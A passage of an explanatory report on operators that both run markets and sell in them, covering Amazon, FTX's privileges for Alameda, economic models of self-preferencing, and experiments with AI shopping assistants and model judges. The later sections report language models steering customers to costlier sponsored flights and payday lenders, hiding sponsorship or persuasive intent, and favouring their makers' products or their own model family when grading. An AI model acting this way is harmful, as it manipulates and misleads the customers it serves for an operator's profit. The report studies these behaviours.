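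Amazon had an internal policy on individual sellers' data before it made these promises. In its *Response to House Judiciary Committee letter on seller data*, Amazon told the US Congress that it was investigating allegations that employees had broken the policy. Even if everyone follows such a policy, it may not be enough, because totals can reveal an individual seller's data. For example, if only Amazon and one other company sell a product, Amazon can subtract its own 400 sales from a total of 1,000 to learn that its rival sold 600.

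AI makes it harder to establish why an operator used private data. The same round of training could improve a shop's search results and teach the model how much customers are willing to pay, without any employee deciding to misuse the data. Encrypted bids and separate memory can limit what information reaches the operator's affiliate, but they do not stop the operator from writing rules that favour it.

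### Privileges that need no private data

Pipeline wrote some of its rules with its affiliate in mind. It required large minimum orders to deter predatory traders, who would have to risk a lot of money to test for a hidden customer. In many cases it set the minimum below the level its published criteria called for, partly to reduce the affiliate's risk of losses, which benefited the affiliate even if it couldn't see anyone's order.

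A ranking can favour an affiliate in a similar way. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report Annex 1* (2026) states that the company's ranking models use no input that distinguishes its own products from other sellers' or identifies sellers that use its delivery service. The report gives the same explanation for product recommendations from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant at the time. Even if that is right, a ranking that gave a lot of weight to fast delivery could favour sellers who pay Amazon to deliver.

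FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, normally closed a customer's positions automatically when losses left too little money to cover them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on the exchange. FTX exempted Alameda from these automatic closures, according to the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), a settlement with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A setting in FTX's code, labelled "Allow Negative", let Alameda keep withdrawing assets when its balance was below zero, and FTX set Alameda's borrowing limit at $65 billion.

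In effect, Alameda could borrow other customers' deposits without their knowledge. By mid-2022 it owed FTX about $8 billion, and FTX executives hid the debt by moving it to an account that did not appear to belong to Alameda. The CFTC (2022) also alleged that Alameda's orders were executed faster than other customers'. BNN Bloomberg's *FTX's Systems Gave Alameda Trades a Secret Speed Edge, CFTC Says* puts the alleged advantage at several milliseconds. A head start like that could help Alameda reach a good price first even if it knew nothing about anyone else's orders.

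On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked balance sheet showing that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article. Alameda's withdrawal privilege became public only in December.

The settlement required FTX and Alameda to pay $8.7 billion in restitution and give up another $4 billion in gains. Payments to customers and lenders through the bankruptcy counted towards the restitution. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). It also upheld an order for him to forfeit $11 billion (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud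 Conviction*).

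## When a dual role harms buyers and sellers, and when it helps them

An operator that favours its own affiliate risks losing its customers' trust, as FTX did, and gives up the commission on each sale the affiliate takes from an outsider. Favouritism is profitable only if the affiliate earns enough to make up for both losses. Even then, buyers are not always worse off. Economists have mostly studied this question with models of conventional online shops, though two papers from autumn 2026 cover markets with AI.

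### When steering pays

Suppose an operator earns a $15 commission when an outsider makes a sale, and a margin of $25 when it sells its own version of the product. Steering a buyer to its own version earns it an extra $10. Suppose also that each steered sale has a 1% chance of coming to light, and that exposure would cost the operator $600 in lost business. The expected cost is $6, so the operator comes out $4 ahead. In general, steering pays when

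own margin > commission + (chance of detection × cost of detection)

Here the right-hand side is $21. If the chance of detection rose to 2%, it would be $27, and the operator would do better to leave the sale to the outsider. An operator whose own margin was only $12 would not steer even if there were no chance of detection.

The calculation assumes that the buyer accepts the substitute. If one steered buyer in five left without buying, the operator's own product would bring in an average of $20 per steered buyer instead of $25, and steering would no longer be profitable. Buyers may be less likely to leave when they use a shopping assistant, because they see fewer alternatives. *A model of biased intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) cites a Forbes report that 85% of Amazon customers chose the recommended Amazon product when shopping by voice. Some of them would presumably have chosen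 it without the recommendation.

The condition does not depend on what the buyer gets. If the operator's version costs the same but is worth $8 less to the buyer, the buyer loses $8 and the outsider loses its whole profit on the sale. If the operator's version suits the buyer better, the same steering benefits the buyer. Etro (2023), in *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing*, would therefore reserve the term self-preferencing for steering that raises the operator's long-run profit and also makes consumers as a whole worse off. That definition leaves out cases where consumers are no worse off but an outsider loses sales despite an equally good offer.

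### How an operator's own product can lower prices

Etro argues that the conditions for harm are rarely met, because a commission already lets the operator profit from other people's products. Suppose the number of buyers is 100 minus the price in dollars. Competing outside sellers can make the product for $20 and reach buyers only through the operator's marketplace. The operator earns the most by charging a commission of $40 per sale. The sellers then charge $60, and the operator earns $1,600 on 40 sales.

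If the operator could make the product itself for $30, it would earn at most $1,225, by selling 35 units at $65, so it would leave the market to the outsiders. If it could make the product for $10, it would sell 45 units at $55 and earn $2,025. It replaces the outsiders only when its costs are lower, and buyers then pay less. *Online trade platforms* (Anderson and Bedre-Defolie, 2022) proves this for a wide range of demand patterns. Forbidding the operator's product would therefore not help buyers, although they pay a monopoly price in either case.

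Buyers can gain more from a dual role when the outside seller is a powerful brand, because the operator and the brand would otherwise each add a margin. Take the same buyers and a brand that can supply the product at no cost. The operator's most profitable fee is $50 per sale. The brand then charges $75, and the operator earns $1,250 on 25 sales. If the operator can make its own version for $20, it earns more, $1,600, by selling only that version at $60. It would replace the brand even if its own version cost $29 to make, and the price would still be only about $65, so buyers can benefit even when the operator is the less efficient producer.

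A dual role can raise prices if the brand also sells through its own website. In one example consistent with Anderson and Bedre-Defolie's model, the brand charges $90 in the marketplace, where it pays a $40 fee, and $70 on its website. Three-quarters of buyers use the website, so the average price is $75. The operator then replaces the brand in the marketplace with its own version. The brand stops using a low price to draw people to its website and focuses on the buyers who like the website most. Both sellers end up charging $80. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie say such an example is difficult to construct, so it is weak evidence that dual roles often raise prices in this way.

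An operator's product can also lower prices even if nobody buys it. Suppose buyers value a brand's headphones at $100, the operator's version at $85 and generic ones at $70. Each pair costs $40 to make, and the commission is $15. Competing makers of the generic pair charge $55, which leaves a buyer $15 better off, so the brand can charge up to $85. The operator would sell its own version for as little as $55, because it would still earn $15, the same as its commission. That offer would leave a buyer $30 better off, so the brand has to cut its price to $70. Even if the operator raised its commission to $20, the brand could charge only $75.

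*Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) finds that banning the dual role can harm consumers even when the operator imitates outsiders and favours itself. *Hybrid Platform Model* (Anderson and Bedre-Defolie, 2021) describes an earlier version of that model, which works much like the headphones example. The best seller makes all the sales, and the extra competition outweighs a higher commission. Its weakest assumption is that all buyers value the products in the same way. If some buyers preferred the operator's headphones, the operator would take sales from outsiders and might prefer fewer rivals.

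Operators may also add products to make their shops more attractive. In *Hybrid Platform Competition*, Li, Li and Luo (2026) find that competing platforms introduce their own products mainly to attract buyers rather than to displace sellers. An operator can offer products that outside sellers don't, and outside sellers can do the same for a retailer that lacks the capacity to stock everything. A dual role may also improve quality control, since an operator can inspect its own stock more easily than goods that outside sellers ship. But it could also inspect outside sellers' goods, so this benefit does not always require a dual role.

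### How it can raise fees and drive outsiders away

*Hybrid Platform Model* reaches a less favourable result by assuming that buyers have different tastes. Many small outsiders each sell their own variant, and they keep joining the marketplace until the last one only just covers its fixed costs. The operator takes a share t of each sale. Prices are then

outsider's price = c ÷ (1 − t) + μ

operator's price = own cost + μ + the fee it would have earned on an outsider's sale

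where c is the outsider's cost of making the product, and μ is larger the more buyers' tastes differ. If both products cost $20 to make, μ is $10 and the fee is 15%, outsiders charge $33.53 and the operator receives $5.03 of that. Its own product costs $35.03, because each sale has to make up for a lost fee. At a fee of 20%, the two prices rise to $35 and $37.

If the fee stayed the same, adding the operator's product would leave buyers no better or worse off on average. They would gain an option, but enough outside sellers would leave to cancel out the gain. The dual role harms buyers because it gives the operator more reason to raise the fee. When a higher fee drives outside sellers away, the operator wins back some of their sales with its own product, which a marketplace with no products cannot do. Buyers then face higher prices and less choice. The better the operator's product, the higher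 the fee it sets, so improving the product leaves buyers worse off.

Anderson and Bedre Defolie (2024) call this "insidious steering" in the published version of *Hybrid platform model*. An investigator who examined only the search results would miss it, because the operator could rank every offer fairly and still tilt the market through its fees.

The result depends heavily on outside sellers having nowhere else to sell and on how readily they enter and leave the marketplace. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie cite a US congressional report in which about 37% of Amazon's outside sellers relied on Amazon for all their income. The rest had other income, so the first assumption fits them less well. The 2024 version adds that the dual role need not harm consumers if outside sellers' decisions to enter respond little enough to the fee.

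Etro uses a similar model to show that an operator's own products can lead it to lower its fee, which reduces prices and widens choice. In Etro's working paper, the fee falls if demand for the operator's products is less sensitive to price and rises if it is more sensitive, so theory alone cannot settle whether Amazon's own products raise or lower its fees. Etro disclosed consulting work for Amazon in that paper, which does not affect the mathematics but is a good reason to check the assumptions against sales data.

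Imitation by the operator can also discourage other sellers from developing new products. Suppose a seller can spend $30,000 developing a product that has a one-in-four chance of earning $160,000. The expected earnings are $40,000, so the seller invests. If the operator copies every success and takes half the earnings, the seller's expected earnings fall to $20,000, so the seller does not invest and buyers never get the product. If the operator copies successes later and takes only a fifth of the earnings, the seller can expect $32,000 and still invests. Buyers may then get both a new product and a cheaper copy.

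Shelegia and Hervas-Drane, in *Retailer-led Marketplaces*, model a retailer that learns about products from the outside sellers it hosts. As Anderson and Bedre-Defolie summarize the work, the retailer can enter the most lucrative markets that outsiders have discovered and give itself the Buy Box. It then charges inattentive buyers as much as they are willing to pay, even though the outsider's offer is cheaper, so buyers get no benefit from the extra competitor.

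*Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that more outside sellers are not always better, because they can saturate a marketplace, and that self-preferencing limits how many join. If an operator could no longer favour itself, it might raise its commission instead and keep out sellers whom buyers would have wanted. In other cases, ending the favouritism would attract more sellers and leave people better off.

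### When a biased recommendation helps

Most of these models concern prices and fees. De Cornière and Taylor find that the effect of bias on the favoured firm's behaviour depends on whether firms earn more by serving customers better or worse.

Suppose two free map services earn money from advertising and have 400 users each. An improvement would cost $1,000 and bring in an extra $2 per user. Neither service makes it, because each would earn only $800 from it. If a search engine owns one of the services and sends it 600 of the 800 users, that service would earn $1,200 from the improvement and so has a reason to make it. De Cornière and Taylor call this congruence, meaning that the same change benefits both the firm and its users. The search engine's bias toward its own service can then leave consumers better off overall, even if some of them preferred the other map.

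De Cornière and Taylor call the opposite case conflict, where a higher price benefits the seller and hurts the customer. Their working paper finds that the favoured seller charges more, because a steady supply of steered buyers reduces its need to compete. The distinction between the two cases is easier to apply to free services, such as Google's maps, than to a shop like Amazon, where a favoured seller might improve its product and raise its price at the same time.

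### An operator's own model in an auction among AI models

AI models could compete for users' requests in an auction. The Google paper *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the highest bidder pays its bid, answers the request and collects a reward based on the answer's quality. A model's value for a request is its expected reward minus the cost of answering. Because models bid less than their values, and by different amounts, the model with the highest value may lose. In the worst case, the market creates only about 63% of the value it would if that model always won.

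Trivedi and colleagues show that an operator can improve this guarantee by entering its own model. It publicly announces the model's value for each request and bids exactly that amount. The bid works as a reserve price, since no outsider can win with a lower bid. Whoever wins is therefore worth at least as much as the in-house model. The auction also secures at least 63% of any additional value that the best model could provide, which gives

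guaranteed share = 63% + 37% × (average in-house value ÷ average best value)

If the best model for each request is worth 10 cents on average and the in-house model is worth 6 cents, the market secures the 6 cents plus 63% of the remaining 4. The total is about 8.5 cents, up from 6.3 cents, which is 63% of the full 10.

The proof requires the operator to bid its model's true value. Its bid would then equal the whole value of the request, so it would make no profit as a bidder. A company that cares about its total profit has a reason to bid more than that. Suppose the in-house model is worth 4 cents and one outsider's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents. The outsider sees the announced bid and, if its own value is higher, bids just enough to beat it. The company earns the most by announcing a bid of 7 cents. The same overbidding tactic works in an ascending auction.

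| Average per request | Honest bid of 4 cents | False bid of 7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's chance of winning | 60% | 30% |
| Outsider's profit | 1.8 cents | 0.45 cents |
| Company's combined profit | 4.0 cents | 4.9 cents |
| Total value created | 5.8 cents | 5.35 cents |

Anyone who believed the false announcement would calculate a guarantee of about 7.3 cents, well above what the market delivers. Publishing the bid does not prevent this, because outsiders cannot see what the in-house model is worth. The market also depends on honest reports of how good each answer was, and an operator that graded the answers could give its rivals unfairly low grades.

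Trivedi and colleagues also simulated such markets, using records of how 110 language models had answered more than 30,000 prompts. In their test of an honest in-house bidder, the markets already achieved about 98% of the possible value, so adding a weak or average in-house model made little difference. A strong one helped mainly in the worst cases, where it raised the share from 94% to 96% in markets with five randomly chosen rivals. These gains are small compared with the risk that a dual role creates if the operator bids dishonestly.

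In a separate test of quality control, the operator admitted only models whose average value on similar prompts was close enough to the strongest model's. A lenient cutoff slightly improved the worst cases. A strict cutoff excluded models that would have given the best answer to particular prompts, and when only the model with the highest average could bid, the market achieved about 91% of the possible value. The operator in this test had no favourite, but one that did could set a strict cutoff to keep out specialist rivals.

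### When an accurate assistant leaves buyers worse off

Buyers can fare badly even when the operator is honest. In the AI shopping model by Guo and colleagues, an accurate shortlist of two products can lead a buyer to a worse choice, because buyers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more between the two products.

In an example that fits their rule, a premium product is worth $200 to a buyer, a mid-range one $150 and a basic one $60. Without AI, the shop displays only the premium product at $100 and the basic one at $20. Price stands out, so the buyer counts only 60% of each product's worth. The premium product seems to offer a gain of $20 ($120 minus $100) and the basic one $16 ($36 minus $20). The buyer chooses the premium product and is actually $100 better off.

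The assistant then finds the mid-range product at another shop for $60, and competition lowers the premium product's price to $95. It correctly recommends both, with the premium product first. But the buyer now expects to gain $25 from the premium product and $30 from the mid-range one, and so switches to the mid-range one. The buyer's real gain is $90, down from $100 before, while the premium product would now have given $105.

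Buyers as a group can gain even when such losses occur. Guo and colleagues find that when the shop stocks both the premium and basic products, the assistant lowers both prices and increases buyers' total gains, but reduces the operator's profit. An agent that chose the product for the buyer would avoid the mistaken comparison, but sellers might then raise their prices because they would no longer face buyers who undervalue quality. In some cases the AI design that the operator prefers leaves both the operator and buyers as a group worse off than the best arrangement without AI.

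Guo and colleagues assume an assistant that doesn't favour any product. An operator that earned more on the mid-range product could exploit the same effect by choosing which products to show together. Every price and quality rating on the list could be correct, and an audit of the ranking would find nothing wrong.

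## How language models behave when the operator has a stake

A language model acting as a shopping assistant may fit neither of the assumptions an economic model can make, that the assistant is honest or that it serves its operator. It follows instructions up to a point, and it has preferences from its training that nobody intended. Both the instructions and the preferences can favour the operator's affiliates. The evidence comes from experiments and simulations, not commercial markets, and newer models have superseded most of those tested.

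### When the operator asks for a sale

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as travel assistants on a flight-booking site. A customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the assistant can offer two flights with similar schedules. One costs $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsors the site, costs $1,200 to $1,500. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice the price, but based on these ranges it costs a little over twice as much on average.

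Wu and colleagues disclosed the sponsorship in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before customers use it. They tried three wordings: an instruction to prioritise displaying the sponsors' flights, an instruction to try to guide customers towards buying them, and a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them. Each version also described the assistant's job as helping or advising customers, which left the model to decide how much to favour the sponsors. The choice of wording made no significant difference.

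Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so bias toward particular airlines cannot explain these rates.

The models also treated rich and poor customers differently. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people with prestigious jobs, such as surgeons, and 49% of the time to poorer people, such as low-paid shift workers. Letting a model reason before it answered widened the gap. Reasoning raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poorer customers by 9 points, though the fall is within the margin of error.

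When Wu and colleagues told these models that the site earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%, the models did not respond consistently to the rate, so it would be too strong to say they were maximizing the company's revenue. They were following an instruction, and a booking site may legitimately promote its partners. But the sponsored flight costs the customer about $750 more than a similar one, and a human travel agent who recommended it because of the sponsorship would be steering the customer.

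Telling models to be loyal to the customer did not reliably stop them from recommending the sponsored flight. When Wu and colleagues told the assistant to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended that flight less often but did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often at rates above 90%.

Other scenarios gave the models different ways to put the sponsor first:

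- The customer asks to book the cheaper airline by name. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored flight in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and on whether it reasoned first. Grok 4.1 Fast always did.
- The customer wants help with a maths problem, and the sponsors are study services. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsor in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did.
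- The customer is short of money, and the sponsors are payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. The system prompt asked for promotion only when the model believed it necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while every other model in this test did so at least 60% of the time.

In the booking scenario, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. However, when models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured sponsors least in the main test, left it out at least 95% of the time. The system prompts did not mention disclosure, so an operator might get more of it by asking.

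### Later tests

The newest models in that study date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight (downloadable) models, including some released after the original tests. These models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. They promoted payday lenders in 96% of trials.

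Such figures depend on small technical choices. Maier and colleagues first measured a rate of only 4.7%, low enough to suggest that the problem hardly existed. The rate was this low because the model they used to grade the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, and their software recorded the missing verdicts as "unclear".

They also found that the average rate fell from 46.9% to 1% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to recommend. This defence works only if the customer thinks to ask for a table, and it would probably help less if the operator chose which flights to include or if the options differed in ways that are harder to compare than price.

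An operator can influence a sale even earlier, through the questions its assistant asks. Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable and a rival pair has a longer battery life. A fair assistant would ask which matters more to the customer. A biased one might ask whether comfort matters more than sound quality, which is the same for both pairs, and leave out battery life. A customer who cares most about battery life may truthfully answer "comfort", and an honest recommender will then suggest the sponsored pair.

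Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this on simulated shoppers. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, asked the question, and the recommender did not know about the sponsorship. When Li told gpt-6-sol only that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product, it asked a fair question in 39 of 40 cases and no choices changed. When Li told it to ask the slanted question, the sponsored product's share rose from 40% to 70%. The first result is encouraging, but it does not show that newer models would pass the flight test, because gpt-6-sol was choosing a question rather than a product.

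### Whether people follow the advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. The figure rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, so a chatbot's wording can influence choices far more than its ranking does.

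A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

The experiments do not show that these buyers were worse off. People who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others did when offered $1 in its place. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were also no worse on average than the rest. If an operator promoted an inferior product of its own, people might be harder to persuade, or they might regret what they chose.

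### Preferences that nobody asked for

A model can favour its maker without being told to. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the products' scores on performance tests. On average, the models ranked their own companies' products 0.2 places higher than the scores justified. The tendency was strongest in OpenAI's models.

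A model that moved its maker up one place in every fifth ranking would produce a gap of 0.2. This bias is small, but it could decide a sale when it moves a product from second place to first. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since performance tests do not measure everything customers value. Models might also overrate well-known companies in general, which would help all three.

Khan and colleagues, who compared models' choices with Amazon's Buy Box, also tested models for hidden preferences among news sources. They put different outlets' names on stories with the same meaning and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet equally often. Several of the 12 models, most of them small, had clear favourites, and the larger ones tended to have stronger preferences.

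Models with strong preferences also tended to agree with one another, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. A little-known seller that one shopping agent overlooks may therefore do no better with another company's agent.

Asking a model about its preferences is a poor way to discover them. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini directly, it seemed to prefer sources with fewer followers, but when choosing between stories, it favoured sources with more. So an operator could sincerely but wrongly report that its model has no favourites.

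### Models that judge their own relatives

Companies often use a language model to grade the output of language models, and the judge may favor its own output. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, had four models score complaint-handling conversations by seven models, including the four judges. They adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was, then compared each judge's scores with those of the other three. Each judge's scores exceeded the others' by the most on its own conversations, with gaps ranging from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

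In each case the judge favoured itself, though Ng and colleagues describe this as a preference for the judge's own model family. GPT-5 gave no significant bonus to GPT-4o, another model in its family, and penalised GPT-4o mini. The bonuses didn't change the top two places, as every judge ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for family preference more directly, using older open-weight models that never judged their own answers. It shows that quality is easily mistaken for bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, but judges from other families gave the same answers 54%, so only the difference of 8 percentage points can count as a family preference. The Yi judge also favoured its own family, even though it gave Yi's answers just under 50%, because the other judges gave them 42%. By this measure, all four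 families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and judges tended to prefer predictable text. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this correlation cannot prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Hiding the names of the models may do little to reduce their bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers favoured their own, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

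Other tests have found less favouritism towards a model's own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge rated its own family more harshly than the other judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in any of three model families. The effect is common but not universal, so an operator would have to test for it with the specific model and task.

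### When a model scores bids

Even a small preference can matter when a model chooses between written offers. Suppose a company uses a model to award 1,000 contracts, each with two equally good proposals. One supplier writes its proposals with a model from the judge's family, and its rival uses a model from another family. Awuni and colleagues measured an average lift of 6.7 percentage points, which would give the first supplier 567 contracts and its rival 433. If one proposal were clearly better, the bias would seldom change the result.

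If a market's operator also makes the model that judges proposals and sells access to it, suppliers that pay for that model are the operator's affiliates. The judge may favour them without anyone having planned it. Other suppliers would then have a reason to switch to the operator's model, even if a competitor's model wrote better proposals.

The order of the offers can matter more than who wrote them. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the positions of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. An operator could therefore win close contests for its affiliate, without altering the criteria, by always showing the affiliate's offer in the position the judge prefers.

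Timing can have a similar effect. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for businesses such as restaurants. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The operator of such a market passes on the messages, so it could help an affiliate by delivering the affiliate's proposals first. FTX allegedly gave Alameda this kind of head start, but Alameda still had to trade at a market price, whereas a customer's agent that takes the first proposal may never compare it with a cheaper one.

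### An operator and sellers that learn separately

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a market in which the operator and the sellers learn to exploit these weaknesses. There are six sellers of differing quality and one AI shopping agent. Each round runs as follows:

1. The operator decides how to rank the products. It can use quality alone, the sellers' payments alone, or one of two mixtures. It also chooses how to award badges such as "Best Seller" and whether to add a decoy, an option meant to make another product look better.
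2. Each seller decides how much persuasive wording to put in its description and how much to bid for a prominent place.
3. The agent scores every product and is more likely to buy one with a higher score.
4. The operator and sellers see what their choices earned and adjust them.

The agent's score is

score = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price) + bias

where the bias depends on the product's position, its badge, its wording and any decoy. The chance of a purchase is proportional to e raised to the score. Suppose one product deserves a score 0.2 higher than another's on quality and price. If nothing else differs, the agent chooses it 55% of the time. If the worse product gets a bonus of 2 for its position, the better one's chance falls to 14%. Affonso made position effects 8 to 10 times as large as the variation in quality and price, to match tests of models such as Claude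 Sonnet 4, which picked products from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

The operator and sellers adjust by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each choice earns and increasingly repeats the best one. The agent does not learn. The operator and sellers each pursue their own profit and never communicate. They don't need information about the agent's bias, since the operator only has to find that selling the top places brings in more money.

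Affonso measures the buyer's gain as the quality of the product minus its price, and compares the outcomes with a market that ranks by quality and has no manipulation:

| Who learns | Change in the buyer's gain |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Operator only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Buyers gain when only the sellers learn, because better sellers earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions. When the operator ranks products by quality, persuasive wording therefore tends to promote good ones. Once the operator sells the top places, a poor seller can buy one where its wording can persuade buyers, and the weakest seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. When both the operator and the sellers learn, buyers' loss is more than twice the 17.4% predicted by adding the separate effects.

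Affonso's operator sells no products, but it has a stake in the result because it earns more from sellers that bid high. "Collusion" overstates what happens, because the operator and the sellers can each profit from the agent's mistakes without the other's cooperation.

The result depends heavily on how the agent responds to position. Position bias alone causes a loss of 29.4%, but when persuasive wording is the only bias, buyers do better than in the fair market. In another test, Affonso fixed the operator's ranking and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' manipulation helped buyers as long as quality kept about a third of the weight in the ranking. When payments alone decided the ranking, the manipulation caused a loss of 69.2%.

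The shopping agent is also a formula with fixed faults, not a working language model. Its developer never corrects it, and the choice rule makes it always buy something, so a bad ranking cannot drive the customer away. A real operator would have to worry that the developer might fix the agent or the customer might leave. Affonso reports that the effect persisted under changes to the learning method and the model's other assumptions, and disappeared only without the agent's biases. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Q-learning, but these tests cannot show how a live language model would respond to the same tricks.

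### One company's agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment at the company's San Francisco office in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. Each of the 69 employees received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised the items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

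Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and only one counted. In two of the others, each person was randomly assigned an agent that was either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

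People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku. Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model either. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices, after allowing for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

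Project Deal did not test whether an operator favours its own side. Anthropic ran the market and supplied all the agents, but participants traded their own belongings, and the better model was assigned at random. The software also gave agents turns at random, so none had a privileged position.

The experiment suggests that an operator could favour some traders without changing the market's rules. It could keep its most capable agent for its own retail business, or for customers who paid more, and give everyone else a weaker one. The price of each sale might change by only a few dollars, and a survey about fairness could fail to detect the favouritism. But the participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and people who bargain with strangers might examine the prices more carefully.

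### Dual agency

Lawyers call it dual agency when one agent represents both sides of a deal, such as an estate agent who acts for both the buyer and the seller of a house. An agent normally owes a principal undivided loyalty, but here each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. In common-law countries, the agent may generally act for both only if both agree after learning the facts that matter to their decision.

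It is debatable whether two Claude agents bargaining with each other are one agent or two. In Project Deal, each agent had its own principal and instructions, like two estate agents from the same firm. The case for treating them as one agent would be stronger if they shared memory, or if Anthropic had trained them to close deals quickly whatever the price.

Informed consent is hard to obtain from the customers of such agents. The company may not know which way its model leans, so it cannot tell them. Buyers would also most like to know the seller's lowest price, but the agent, like a human dual agent, owes it to the seller to keep that secret.

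Someone who signs up for a shopping agent may also accept its terms only once, long before it bargains over anything, with little idea what the conflict of interest will cost them. A house buyer, by contrast, can consider the conflict while looking at a particular house and price. Even a clear warning at the moment of choice may do little, since most people still chose sponsored books when Salvi and colleagues warned them and labelled the products.

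Sally Hubbard argues in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The experiment with labelled books gives some reason to doubt that users' understanding would be enough.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments puts a language model in charge of a market in which its own company has a stake. The travel assistants in the flight test were instructed to favour sponsors, but they advised a single customer and didn't run a contest between bidders. The judges picked winners but weren't told that anyone would profit from the result. Affonso's operator both ran the market and profited from it, but it was a simple learning program. Wadi and Ma (2026), whom Li cites, varied whom a shopping agent worked for, which is closer to a test of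 loyalty than of running a market.

A direct test could use an auction for supply contracts. The model would receive two written bids, apply published criteria for price, quality and delivery, and name a winner. Researchers would write pairs of equally good bids and assign one of each pair to the affiliate at random. An impartial operator would choose the affiliate half the time. The researchers could repeat the test under several conditions:

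- The model knows nothing about who owns the bidders.
- The model knows that its own company owns one of them.
- The model also knows that the company will judge its work by the group's total profit.
- The model knows all this and has an explicit instruction to treat the bidders equally.

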